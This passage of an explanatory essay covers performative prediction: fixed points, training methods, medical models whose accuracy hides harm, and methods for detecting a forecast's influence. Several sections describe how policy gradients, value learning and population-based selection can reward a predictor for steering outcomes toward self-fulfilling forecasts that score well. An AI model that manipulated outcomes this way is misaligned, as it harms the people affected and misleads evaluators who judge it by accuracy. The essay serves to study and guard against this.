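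The proof holds however people respond, so it covers the central bank that lends only when the forecast of a run is 50% or more. In that case, full retraining would make the forecast alternate between 10% and 90%. If the forecaster instead retrains on all its past data, its forecasts hover around 50%.

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method for convex losses that also needs few releases, roughly d·log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted error. Earlier methods needed a number of releases that grew as a power of 1/δ. Farina and Perdomo also prove that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the method's mixture gives a single stable model.

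But being a stable mixture is a much weaker condition than being a fixed point. Suppose the newspaper publishes 30% on half of the days and 75% on the others. Neither forecast is a fixed point of the bank's curve, but the mixture is stable because its expected squared error is 0.182, while the best single forecast for all those days, about 51%, would have an error of 0.250. The theorems also don't determine which of many stable mixtures an algorithm will produce.

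### The oracle game

Treutlein and Hudson describe stop-gradient prediction as a game between two players. One player chooses the forecast p and receives the score S(p, q). The other chooses a belief q about the chance of a run and receives a higher reward the closer q is to f(p). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, so the first chooses p = q and the second chooses q = f(p). The equilibria are therefore exactly the fixed points of f.

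The two players could be parts of one AI system, with one part producing forecasts and another updating the world model. The system could then reason through something like the retraining table before publishing anything. But the game for the bank has three equilibria, including the 60% that retraining moves away from, so you can't tell which forecast the system will publish just from knowing that it plays this game. That depends on how the two parts adjust to each other and where they start.

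The order of moves also matters. If the forecasting player moves first and knows that the belief will follow, it will choose p to maximise S(p, f(p)), which gives the performatively optimal forecast. A predictor with the same scoring rule and the same knowledge of the bank can therefore publish either a fixed point or an exaggeration, depending on whether it treats the belief as settled or as something its forecast will change.

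Treutlein and Hudson also have a no-regret result, with a more demanding comparison than Farina and Perdomo's. Their forecaster competes with an expert who knows the chance f(p) that each published forecast p produces. When the newspaper publishes 30%, the expert reports 24.6%, and when it publishes 75%, the expert reports 77.2%. A forecaster who mixes 30% and 75% therefore has regret every day. They prove that, under mild conditions, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average gap between p and f(p) does.

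The forecasts don't have to converge for this to happen. A newspaper that alternated between 10% and 90% forever would have no regret, because each forecast would be accurate. If the forecasts do converge, the limit is a fixed point. This relies on scoring the expert on the outcomes that the forecaster's own answers produced. If the expert were instead scored on the outcomes that the expert's answers would have produced, a forecaster could avoid regret only by being performatively optimal.

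A prediction market can get close to a fixed point even when every trader tries to maximise their score. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and the error of each report is proportional to the trader's weight. Under the quadratic score with a response slope of 1, a trader with 1% of the weight misreports by at most half a percentage point. The market's forecast is therefore close to a fixed point if every trader has a small weight, but a trader with a large weight can still move it away from one.

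### How training can lose the stop-gradient

Training arrives at fixed points because it does not reward a forecast for changing the outcome. Some common methods do reward this, often unintentionally.

Policy-gradient methods, for example, try slightly different forecasts and make those that scored well more likely. Each forecast is scored on what happened after it was published, so the adjustment estimates the whole derivative of S(p, f(p)), including the influence term. For the bank under the quadratic score, this moves the boundary between calm and panic from 60% to about 52%. A newspaper that starts at 55% would end at 10% with stop-gradient training but at 100% with a policy gradient.

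In value learning, the system keeps an estimate of the average score that followed each forecast. It tries forecasts at random, then publishes the one with the highest estimate. The estimates converge to S(p, f(p)), so for the bank the system will publish 100%. Unlike a policy gradient, which compares only nearby forecasts, the system has tried every forecast, so its starting point doesn't affect the result.

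Developers can also undo the effect of the stop-gradient when they choose between systems. Suppose the newspaper tests one version that publishes 90% and another that publishes 100%, each in its own set of towns. The first scores 0.82 on average and the second 0.892, so the newspaper keeps the second, though its forecasts are less accurate. It would need to observe a few hundred banks for each version to distinguish this difference clearly from chance. If the newspaper published only one forecast and scored both versions on the outcomes that followed, the version closer to the actual chance would score higher. As Treutlein and Hudson note, a search over training settings raises the same problem if it ranks them by total score over a period in which early forecasts affect later outcomes.

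Keeping the stop-gradient throughout training does not guarantee how the system will behave afterwards. Treutlein and Hudson write that a model may learn some other objective that happened to fit the training examples, and pursue it on new questions.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this kind of selection changes what very simple learners do. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could gain by influencing its future data but does not learn to do so. They gave learners such an incentive and measured how often the learners acted on it.

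In one test, the learner predicted two random numbers at each step. Both had an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction for each was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them raised the expected squared error at that step by at least 0.25, but it made the next step easier by removing all randomness from the other number. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

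The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training without changing the scoring. This method trains many learners in parallel and selects among them by regularly replacing the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often gave the inaccurate prediction that made the future easier to predict.

The other test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner played against its own previous move. Defecting gained half a point at that step and lost a full point at the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only their points at the current step, so they should always have defected. Simple learners did, but population-based training again produced a lot of cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals between replacements.

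Q-learning, a form of value learning, sometimes failed this test without any population. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner mostly cooperated, and it continued to do so in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. It credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. These failures required a particular starting memory and first state, and without them the learner always defected. The 10 in 30 figure is therefore evidence that such failures can happen, but not an estimate of how common they are.

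Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training reached high accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. When learners with the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it.

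The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its influence. This brought behaviour in the two simple tests close to normal, though with ten learners and the shortest interval, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users.

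These learners were tiny, so the experiments provide little evidence about how strong the effect would be in a large model. The prisoner's dilemma player had a single parameter, and the recommender was a small network in a world that its designers describe as extremely crude. But none of the learners needed to represent its own influence on the world, because selection by results was enough to favour those whose influence happened to be useful.

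### One training run and many generations of models

A single training run on old records involves no feedback, because the outcomes happened before the model existed. Feedback begins when the developer releases the model. Depositors respond to its forecasts, and the developer trains the next model on records that include their responses. The outcomes are fixed within each run, but from one model to the next the forecast moves from p to f(p), as the newspaper's does in the retraining table.

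Each round can then take a long time. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A newspaper that replaced its model once a year would need eleven years to move from 75% to within half a point of 90%. Each new model would correct a small underestimate by the one before. To the developers, this would look like ordinary progress in accuracy, or like a bank slowly getting riskier.

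Training on all past records rather than just the latest slows this down but doesn't change where the forecasts end up. If the first forecast is 30% and each generation's data count equally, the tenth model still publishes about 20%, compared with 10% if each model trained on only the latest data. Treutlein and Hudson prove a similar result for a design by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the forecaster learns from the average of its past losses. If its forecasts converge to a figure strictly between 0% and 100%, that figure is a fixed point.

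These calculations assume that the response map stays the same, which is doubtful over a decade. Depositors may trust the newspaper more after several accurate forecasts, or remember a panic for years. Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to outcomes that depend on the whole history of released models. A no-regret algorithm still does as well on average as any single model would have done on the same outcomes. But if the response map keeps changing, there may be no fixed points for the algorithm to converge to.

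Between generations of models, developers also keep the designs and training methods whose released models scored well, and drop the others. This is an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with people doing the copying. If each model's forecasts helped produce the outcomes it was scored on, this selection rewards influence. It can then move the newspaper's forecasts past 90% towards 100%, even if every training run treated its outcomes as given.

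## Can a self-fulfilling prediction be accurate and still be a bad one?

Yes. Suppose two newspapers each cover many banks like the one in the example, and training has led one to forecast a 10% chance of a run at each bank and the other to forecast 90%. About 10% of the first newspaper's banks then suffer runs, and about 90% of the second's. Both newspapers are well calibrated, and their expected quadratic scores are equal. But the second newspaper's readers live through nine times as many runs, and its records contain no sign that a different forecast would have prevented most of them.

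### Passing every test of accuracy

The auditor could try more demanding tests. A forecaster is calibrated if events that it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo uses a stronger standard made up of many tests, each defined by a weighting c(x, p) that can depend on the known facts x about a case and on the forecast p. The forecaster passes a test if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if c is 1 for rural banks and 0 for the rest, the test compares forecasts with outcomes among rural banks only. This kind of calibration is performative because the outcomes are the ones that follow the forecaster's own published forecasts.

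A forecaster can always learn to pass such tests, even if the response map has jumps. One method is to add up, for each figure it might publish, its past errors on similar occasions. If forecasts near 30% have been too low and forecasts near 40% too high, it publishes the figure in between where the errors balance. If the sum has the same sign everywhere, it publishes 0% or 100%. Whatever happens next, the new error can't systematically reinforce the old ones, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of cases and the average shrinks towards zero. Once trained, the forecaster answers each new question with a rule chosen at random from those it used during training.

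The randomness matters when the response map jumps over the diagonal, as it did with the central bank's loans. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one percentage point below it otherwise.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.193 |
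| 50% | 51% | 0.250 |
| 50.1% | 49.1% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.193 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.010 |

A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a figure very slightly above it will see the event happen half the time. The forecaster passes every test whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, because such a test gives the two figures almost the same weight. A test limited to forecasts of exactly 50% would show that the event happened 51% of the time, but an auditor would need about 10,000 such forecasts to distinguish that from chance.

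The forecaster's performative risk (its expected loss on the outcomes it induces) is about 0.25. This is almost the worst available (forecasts of 49% and 51% have a risk of 0.2501), and 25 times the risk of publishing 0% or 100%. The forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. But as Perdomo points out, someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might think that the forecaster was excellent and had no influence.

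Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes. Whether that is desirable depends heavily on which outcome it steers towards. In his example, forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same low risk, though the first almost always prevents the event and the second almost guarantees it. He notes that a designer can choose a loss function that favours a particular outcome, but then someone has to decide which outcome is good.

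### When a more harmful model looks better

In medicine, a model's measured performance can improve because its predictions are hurting patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre uses past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with better predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients it would help most.

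For example, suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours. Of these, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months either way.

| | Centre treats everyone | Centre follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
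| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't, which is called discrimination. Here it is the probability that the model predicts a higher chance of survival for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

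The proofs cover a simple setting. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the model adds one yes-or-no feature that doctors had ignored, and the hospital now treats only patients on one side of a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats those with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, and treatment never lowers the chance of that outcome, the AUC can't fall. The new policy is harmful if it takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a harmful one. Neither result depends on the model's accuracy on past records, so successful validation on those records doesn't show that the model is safe to use.

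In this setting, if survival or risk has changed at all, an evaluator can work out whether the model did harm from the change in AUC and the treatment policy:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat low-risk patients only | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Treat low-risk patients only | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat high-risk patients only | Beneficial | Harmful |
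| Treat no one | Treat high-risk patients only | Harmful | Beneficial |

A model's AUC can fall because people used its predictions to prevent bad outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If staff give high-risk patients extra care and those patients stay well, the predictions look wrong. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then withdraw it, even though it was helping.

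Checking calibration reveals the harm at first, because the centre's model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive after the change. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If its predictions match both the old and the new survival rates, those rates must be the same, so either no one's treatment changed or the change had no effect.

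But developers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and they often respond to drift by retraining the model. A retrained model would predict 20% for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow-growing ones. Doctors would go on withholding the treatment, so the model would be calibrated and would be a fixed point. Retraining would remove the visible error, but the model would still be harmful. Its expected squared error would also be lower than under the old policy (0.20 instead of 0.24), although fewer patients would survive.

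With a different threshold, there are two fixed points. Suppose doctors withhold radiotherapy only when predicted survival is below 30%. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, a prediction of 40% leads to treatment and a 40% chance of survival, while a prediction of 20% leads to no treatment and a 20% chance. Both predictions are accurate, but the expected squared error is 0.24 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A predictor that selects the fixed point with the lower expected error would therefore predict 20%, halving the patient's chance of survival.

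### How success hides the fault

When a forecast turns out wrong, people usually look for the reason. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions give them no such prompt, and so produce "errors without error signals". They imagine police captains whose software predicts crime hotspots each day but, because of a bug, picks them essentially at random. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, they record more crime there, and the predictions seem right. Another captain changes only which officers patrol the hotspots, not how many. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and realises something is wrong. A captain who sent officers away from the hotspots would notice too.

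The predictions are equally worthless in each precinct, but the first captain comes to trust them more. If the data scientists train the next version on her precinct's records, the training data will include the effects of the bug. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible, because the data scientists thought they were only forecasting crime and the captain thought she was only responding to a forecast.

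King and Mertens accept that a control group, in which nobody uses the predictions, could expose the problem. Their argument doesn't imply that every successful forecaster is suspect. A track record is evidence of skill to the extent that an unskilled forecaster would have done worse. The first captain's record is poor evidence of skill because random predictions produced it.

Some evidence of this problem comes from hospitals. After a cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support from comatose patients who they think won't recover. The patients then die, which appears to confirm the prognosis. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at one centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest when doctors may have held back some treatment. Experts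 reviewed each of these cases, and in 64% of them at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of recovery with continued treatment.

The experts often disagreed, and all of them put the chance at 1% or more in only 16% of cases. Their experience also came from patients whose treatment ended early, so their estimates may have the same bias. Without such estimates, the records only place the share of all patients who could have had a good outcome between 26%, if every one of these deaths was unavoidable, and 86%, if every one was a possible recovery.

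Some predictions of a poor outcome hold up when treatment continues. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Missing eye reflexes in the first week were an unreliable sign, since 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had lacked them. But none of the 16 patients with two or more bad signs by the end of the second week had a good outcome a year later. That is a small sample, though two larger studies, in South Korea and Italy, also found no false positives when two signs agreed. So a prediction that leads doctors to end treatment may still be right about what treatment could have achieved, although the death that follows isn't evidence either way.

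### What is an accurate forecast worth to its reader?

A defender of stable predictions can reply that they are at least accurate, which is valuable to anyone whose choices don't affect the outcome. An insurer can use the 90% forecast to price a policy against a bank run correctly, but would overcharge if the newspaper published the score maximiser's 100%.

Each depositor is in much the same position as the insurer. Once the newspaper has published 90%, a depositor with a small account can't stop the run and is better off withdrawing. But thousands of depositors reason this way, and together they cause the run. They would have been better off if the newspaper had published 10%, which would have been just as accurate.

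The reply is weakest for readers who can change the outcome. Suppose a doctor reads that a patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 20% chance of surviving six months. That figure is accurate if she follows the centre's policy and withholds radiotherapy, but radiotherapy would double the patient's chance. If she assumes the chance is 20% whatever she does, she will wrongly conclude that treatment is futile. To decide, she needs the chance of survival with and without radiotherapy, and the forecast gives her only the chance without it.

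A self-fulfilling prediction may be accurate only for the people whose outcomes the evaluator has seen. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies what a model's performance on a sample, such as an app's existing users, implies about a wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite.

### What must an evaluator observe besides accuracy?

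If a predictor keeps giving the same answer, its record shows only what happens under that answer. To judge whether the answer was good, an evaluator also needs to know what would have happened under another answer and to decide which outcome is better.

For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and compares their patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would compare 40% survival with 50%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 400 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same caregiver tend to have similar outcomes. Comparing survival before and after deployment is easier, but other things may have changed at the same time.

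Such a trial compares outcomes with and without the model, but it doesn't show what a different prediction would have done for a particular patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest building models that predict outcomes under each possible treatment. These models need either large trials or records of everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

Without this kind of evidence, a prediction can also go out of date unnoticed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that excludes patients from ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted survival is below 10%. If the technology improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to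 outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This can help only if the records show which outcomes were influenced and there are enough others to learn from.

The newspaper can't responsibly publish a 90% forecast about a calm bank just to see whether depositors panic. An evaluator would have to estimate the rest of the curve from weaker evidence, such as what happened at similar banks whose depositors never saw a forecast.

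## What does recording whether an answer was consulted allow a model to learn?

To learn from banks whose depositors never saw a forecast, a developer has to know which banks those were. One way to keep track is to record a consultation variable C, which is 1 if people read the published answer and 0 if they did not. Ordinary records mix together how banks behave without a forecast and how forecasts affect them, but a model trained on data that includes C can in principle learn the two separately.

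The causal graph has four nodes: the bank's circumstances, the answer, C, and the outcome (run or no run). Arrows lead from the circumstances to each of the others, because the predictor computes its answer from the bank's accounts, people look up forecasts more often for banks that worry them, and weak banks suffer more runs. Another arrow leads from the answer to the outcome, but the answer has an effect only if C is true, meaning someone read it. There may also be an arrow from the answer to C, since people share alarming forecasts more widely than dull ones.

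On this graph, "the chance of a run" could mean any of the following:

- The chance if nobody reads the answer, P(run | do(C = 0)). Call this the unread risk, b.
- The chance if people read a particular answer q, P(run | do(C = 1), do(answer = q)). This is the response map, f(q).
- The average over both. If people read the answer in a random share r of cases, this is (1 − r)b + r f(q).

The notation do(C = 0) means that someone intervenes to stop people reading the answer. Intervening can give a very different figure from finding a bank whose forecast nobody happened to read.

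The risk when no one reads the forecast matters because an accurate forecast can hide it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Doctors treat more intensively when a risk score is higher. The score might settle at 30% if developers keep retraining it on patients whose doctors have read it, because a score of 30% prompts moderate treatment that brings the risk to 30%. The score is then a fixed point, but the patient gets milder treatment than an untreated risk of 50% calls for.

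### Why a log of C is not enough

Suppose half of all banks are fragile and half are sound, and people mostly look up the fragile ones.

| | Fragile banks | Sound banks | All banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run if unread | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Share whose forecasts people read | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of the unread records | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Four fifths of the unread records come from sound banks, so the run rate in these records is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The true unread risk is 17.5%. Collecting more records would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 17.5%.

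Comparing banks whose forecasts were read with those whose forecasts weren't is also misleading. Even if forecasts had no effect, 25% of the first group would have runs, because most of those banks are fragile. A model trained on the log might estimate that reading a forecast raises the risk of a run by 15 percentage points.

If the records also listed which banks were fragile, the developer could work out the risk of a run when the forecast goes unread, separately for fragile banks and for the others, and average the two to get 17.5%. But this correction needs a record of everything that affects both whether depositors read the forecast and whether a run happens. A rumour that isn't in the data, for example, may lead depositors to look up the forecast and also make a run more likely.

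Doctors' records have the same problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider using data from patients whose doctors choose not to look at a risk score. This works only if those doctors and their patients are typical. Using all untreated patients is worse, because ordinary care without a score still includes some treatment. Recording the treatment and correcting for it is not enough either, because doctors also act on things they notice that aren't in the records, and a score can change how much weight they give those things.

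### Withholding answers at random

A developer can avoid all this by tossing a coin to decide which answers to withhold. The toss doesn't depend on the banks' circumstances, so there is no longer an arrow from the circumstances to C. About half of the banks whose answers are withheld will be fragile, and runs will occur at about 17.5% of the whole group. With 1,000 banks in the group, the estimate would usually be within 2.4 percentage points of the true rate.

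Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose this for medical risk scores. They would withhold the score for a random group of patients, who still receive ordinary care, and train the next version on that group only. Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin to help prevent it. A score retrained on patients whose doctors had seen the earlier score would understate the risk of the people the earlier score had helped.

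Some women in the withheld group will miss out on aspirin they would have been given if the score had been used. But if the group is too small, the next score will be inaccurate for everyone else. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method of balancing these harms put the best group size at 10,271, or 2.6%, and another put it at 13,313. The expected number of cases was about 8,170 under both, so the exact size matters little. These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because they depend on synthetic data about how quickly the score improves with more patients.

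*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that the group whose scores are withheld can also serve as the control group of a trial, much like the one van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. Developers who withhold scores for every update can repeat the comparison each time.

Whether the newspaper should withhold a forecast depends on how publishing it would affect the outcome. Suppose a fragile bank has a 30% risk of a run if its depositors see no forecast. If publishing a forecast of 10% would calm them enough to lower the risk to 10%, withholding it leaves the risk three times as high. If the newspaper would instead have published a self-fulfilling forecast of 90%, withholding it protects the bank.

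### When the answer is a fixed function of the circumstances

Random withholding, like a trial of a medical model, can't show what a different answer would have done. Most predictors give the same answer whenever the circumstances are the same, so it is hard to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the circumstances.

Suppose the newspaper scores each bank's weakness from 0% to 100% and always publishes that score as its forecast. Suppose also that among banks with a given score whose forecasts people read, the share that suffer runs equals the score. These records would fit perfectly if weakness explained every run and forecasts did nothing, if depositors looked only at the forecast, or if weakness and the forecast each accounted for half. But the three explanations imply different results if the newspaper instead publishes 10% for a bank with a weakness of 60%. The chance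 of a run would be 60% under the first, 10% under the second, and 35% under the third.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this ambiguity is general. If a forecaster's answers affect outcomes and are a fixed function of the circumstances, then records of circumstances, answers and outcomes do not determine the effect of the answers without a further assumption.

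Recording the answers can even make a model's predictions worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used American census data and simulated the effects of forecasts. They trained models on outcomes under one forecaster and tested them on outcomes under a very different one. When the first forecaster's answers were a fixed linear function of the circumstances, a model that used the answers as an input made larger errors than one that ignored them. It had attributed everything to the forecast, including what the circumstances would have caused anyway.

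They identify conditions under which the effect can be recovered, if the records include the forecasts. The most reliable is randomness in the forecasts, and in their experiments a small amount of noise was enough. But a developer who only has records of forecasts between 50% and 70% can't learn the effect of a 10% forecast without assuming something about the shape of the curve. Randomness is also not always acceptable. A lender that randomised its credit scores would be charging people random interest rates, which regulators do not currently allow.

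Another condition is that the forecaster publishes only a few distinct answers. For example, the newspaper might label each bank "low risk" or "high risk". Banks just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in runs there must come from the label. This gives the label's effect for banks near the cut-off. To extend it to the others, the developer must assume that the label adds the same amount to every bank's risk.

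A forecast's effect can also show up when the forecaster's formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the circumstances. Suppose bank runs would increase in a straight line with a bank's weakness if there were no forecasts, but the forecast includes the square of weakness. If runs then increase along a curve, the curvature must come from the forecast. This inference requires knowing that the line would otherwise have been straight, which a developer rarely knows about banks.

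Random withholding therefore solves only part of the problem. For banks with a weakness of 60%, it reveals the risk when the answer goes unread and the effect of publishing 60%. The effect of publishing 10% can be learned only by publishing 10% for some of those banks. Bengio and colleagues suggest a safer approach, which is to train the model on the results of toy situations where an answer can affect the outcome. The model might learn from these that answers can have effects, but it would still have to work out how strongly real depositors respond.

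### Testing for influence by varying the answer

A developer may want to know whether answers have any influence before measuring the whole response map. Comparing outcomes after high and low forecasts can't settle this, because a good forecaster gives high forecasts to weak banks. Runs would be more common after high forecasts even if nobody read them.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning one of two predictions to each case by a coin toss and then comparing the outcomes with a standard statistical test. If the event has chance a₀ after one prediction and a₁ after the other, and s is the sum of the two, they estimate that each group needs

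N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

cases. For the bank, publishing 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run and publishing 30% leads to a 24.6% chance, so the formula gives 52 banks in each group. To distinguish a forecast of 10% from one of 11%, it gives about 40,000. These are optimistic figures, because the formula sets the average test result equal to the threshold for detection. With that many cases, the test would detect the influence only about half of the time. It would take about twice as many to detect it four times out of five.

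Gower-Winter and Krempl call the cases where a developer can't run enough trials "regions of indistinguishability". In such a region, a negative result is only weak evidence that there is no influence. The test also compares averages over all cases, so it can miss an influence that raises the risk for some banks and lowers it for others.

They found no existing dataset about the influence of predictions, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some of its recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. This shows that the test can work on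 real records, but it doesn't show how much influence real forecasts have, because a position on a page isn't a forecast.

An older method makes smaller changes. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013), Wager, Chamandy and colleagues add a little random noise to each prediction before releasing it and check whether later predictions respond to the noise. Nothing else depends on the noise, so any response must come from the predictions' own influence. They added artificial feedback to about 100,000 search engine records and used the method to recover the feedback's approximate shape.

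The newspaper could do the same by adding noise of about two points to its forecasts near 10%. The true slope of the response map there is 0.4. Estimating this slope with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 22,500 banks, according to the formula that Wager and colleagues derive. Noise of 20 points would reduce that number to 225, but it would sometimes push a forecast across the 60% boundary between calm and panic.

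Adding noise to the published answer shows how the outcome changes from one answer to another, but not the unread risk. Wager and colleagues had to arbitrarily set the average feedback to zero, because adding a constant would have fitted their data equally well. An experimenter can therefore vary the answer to learn the slope of f and withhold it to learn b.

Answers can also influence which cases turn up. For example, if a filter lets certain messages through, people may send more of them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by giving different labels to different kinds of case, swapping the labels at regular intervals, and checking whether the mix of cases changes in response. In simulations, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%, and detection became less reliable as the deployed model handled more of the cases.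 Developers therefore have to let the test, rather than the model, label a fair number of cases to find out whether predictions have this influence.

### How often people read the answer

A predictor often has to answer before anyone knows whether people will read the answer. Its forecast is then accurate on average if it is a fixed point of the mixed map

(1 − r)b + r f(p).

The slope of the mixed map is r times the slope of f. For the bank, the slope of f is at most about 1.245, so if r is below about 0.80, the mixed map has a slope below 1 everywhere and therefore only one fixed point, whatever the unread risk.

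The extra fixed points often disappear sooner. For a fragile bank with an unread risk of 30%, the formula gives:

| Share of cases in which people read the answer | Fixed points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10%, 60%, 90% |
| 98% | 10.7%, 63.2%, 86.2% |
| 95% | 11.7% |
| 80% | 16.9% |
| 50% | 24.9% |
| 0% | 30% |

For this bank, the panic is no longer an accurate answer once about 5% of cases go unread. The least favourable unread risk is near 60%. At that risk, all three fixed points remain until r falls to about 81%.

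Here r is a share of cases, and in each case either the depositors read the forecast or they don't. If 80% of the depositors at one bank read it, the result could be different, because seeing them queue may frighten the rest.

The calculation also assumes that r is the same for every answer. If people ignore dull forecasts but everyone reads an alarming one, r would be 1 at a forecast of 90%. The chance of a run would then be 90%, so the panic forecast would again be a fixed point, however few people read the low forecasts.

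Having only one fixed point doesn't make the forecast accurate for its readers. When people read the answer in 80% of cases, the fixed point is 16.9%, which averages a 13.7% risk when they read it and a 30% risk when they don't. Anyone who sees the forecast faces the 13.7% risk, so 16.9% is too high for them. A predictor with C in its world model can estimate the two risks separately. But if it then reports the risk given that people read its answer, r is effectively 1 and all three fixed points return.

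A lower r also changes the report a score maximiser gives. With an unread risk of 30% and half of the cases unread, the best report under the quadratic score is about 11.5%, down from 100% when everyone read the forecast. The average chance of a run is then 20.3%. The newspaper no longer causes a panic, but its forecast is off by almost nine points, compared with five when everyone read it. Whether a predictor uses what it knows about b, f and r in this way depends on how developers train it.

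### What the records miss

All of this assumes that C is correct. If a bank's forecast is withheld but its depositors hear it from a relative, the log will still show C = 0. Suppose the risk is 30% when depositors don't know the forecast, a forecast of 10% lowers it to 10%, and the forecast reaches a quarter of the withheld banks by word of mouth. The records with C = 0 will then show a risk of 25%. A developer would conclude that the forecast lowers the risk by 15 points, when it lowers it by 20.

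An answer can also affect people who never hear about it. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of travel times, which depend on the routes that an app recommends to other drivers. A driver without the app still meets the traffic that its recommendations create. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) notes that earlier work usually treats the people predicted as independent of one another, which leaves out such effects. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list the same assumption among the limits of their results. A developer could reduce the problem by withholding answers from whole towns instead of single households, but would then have fewer separate cases to compare.

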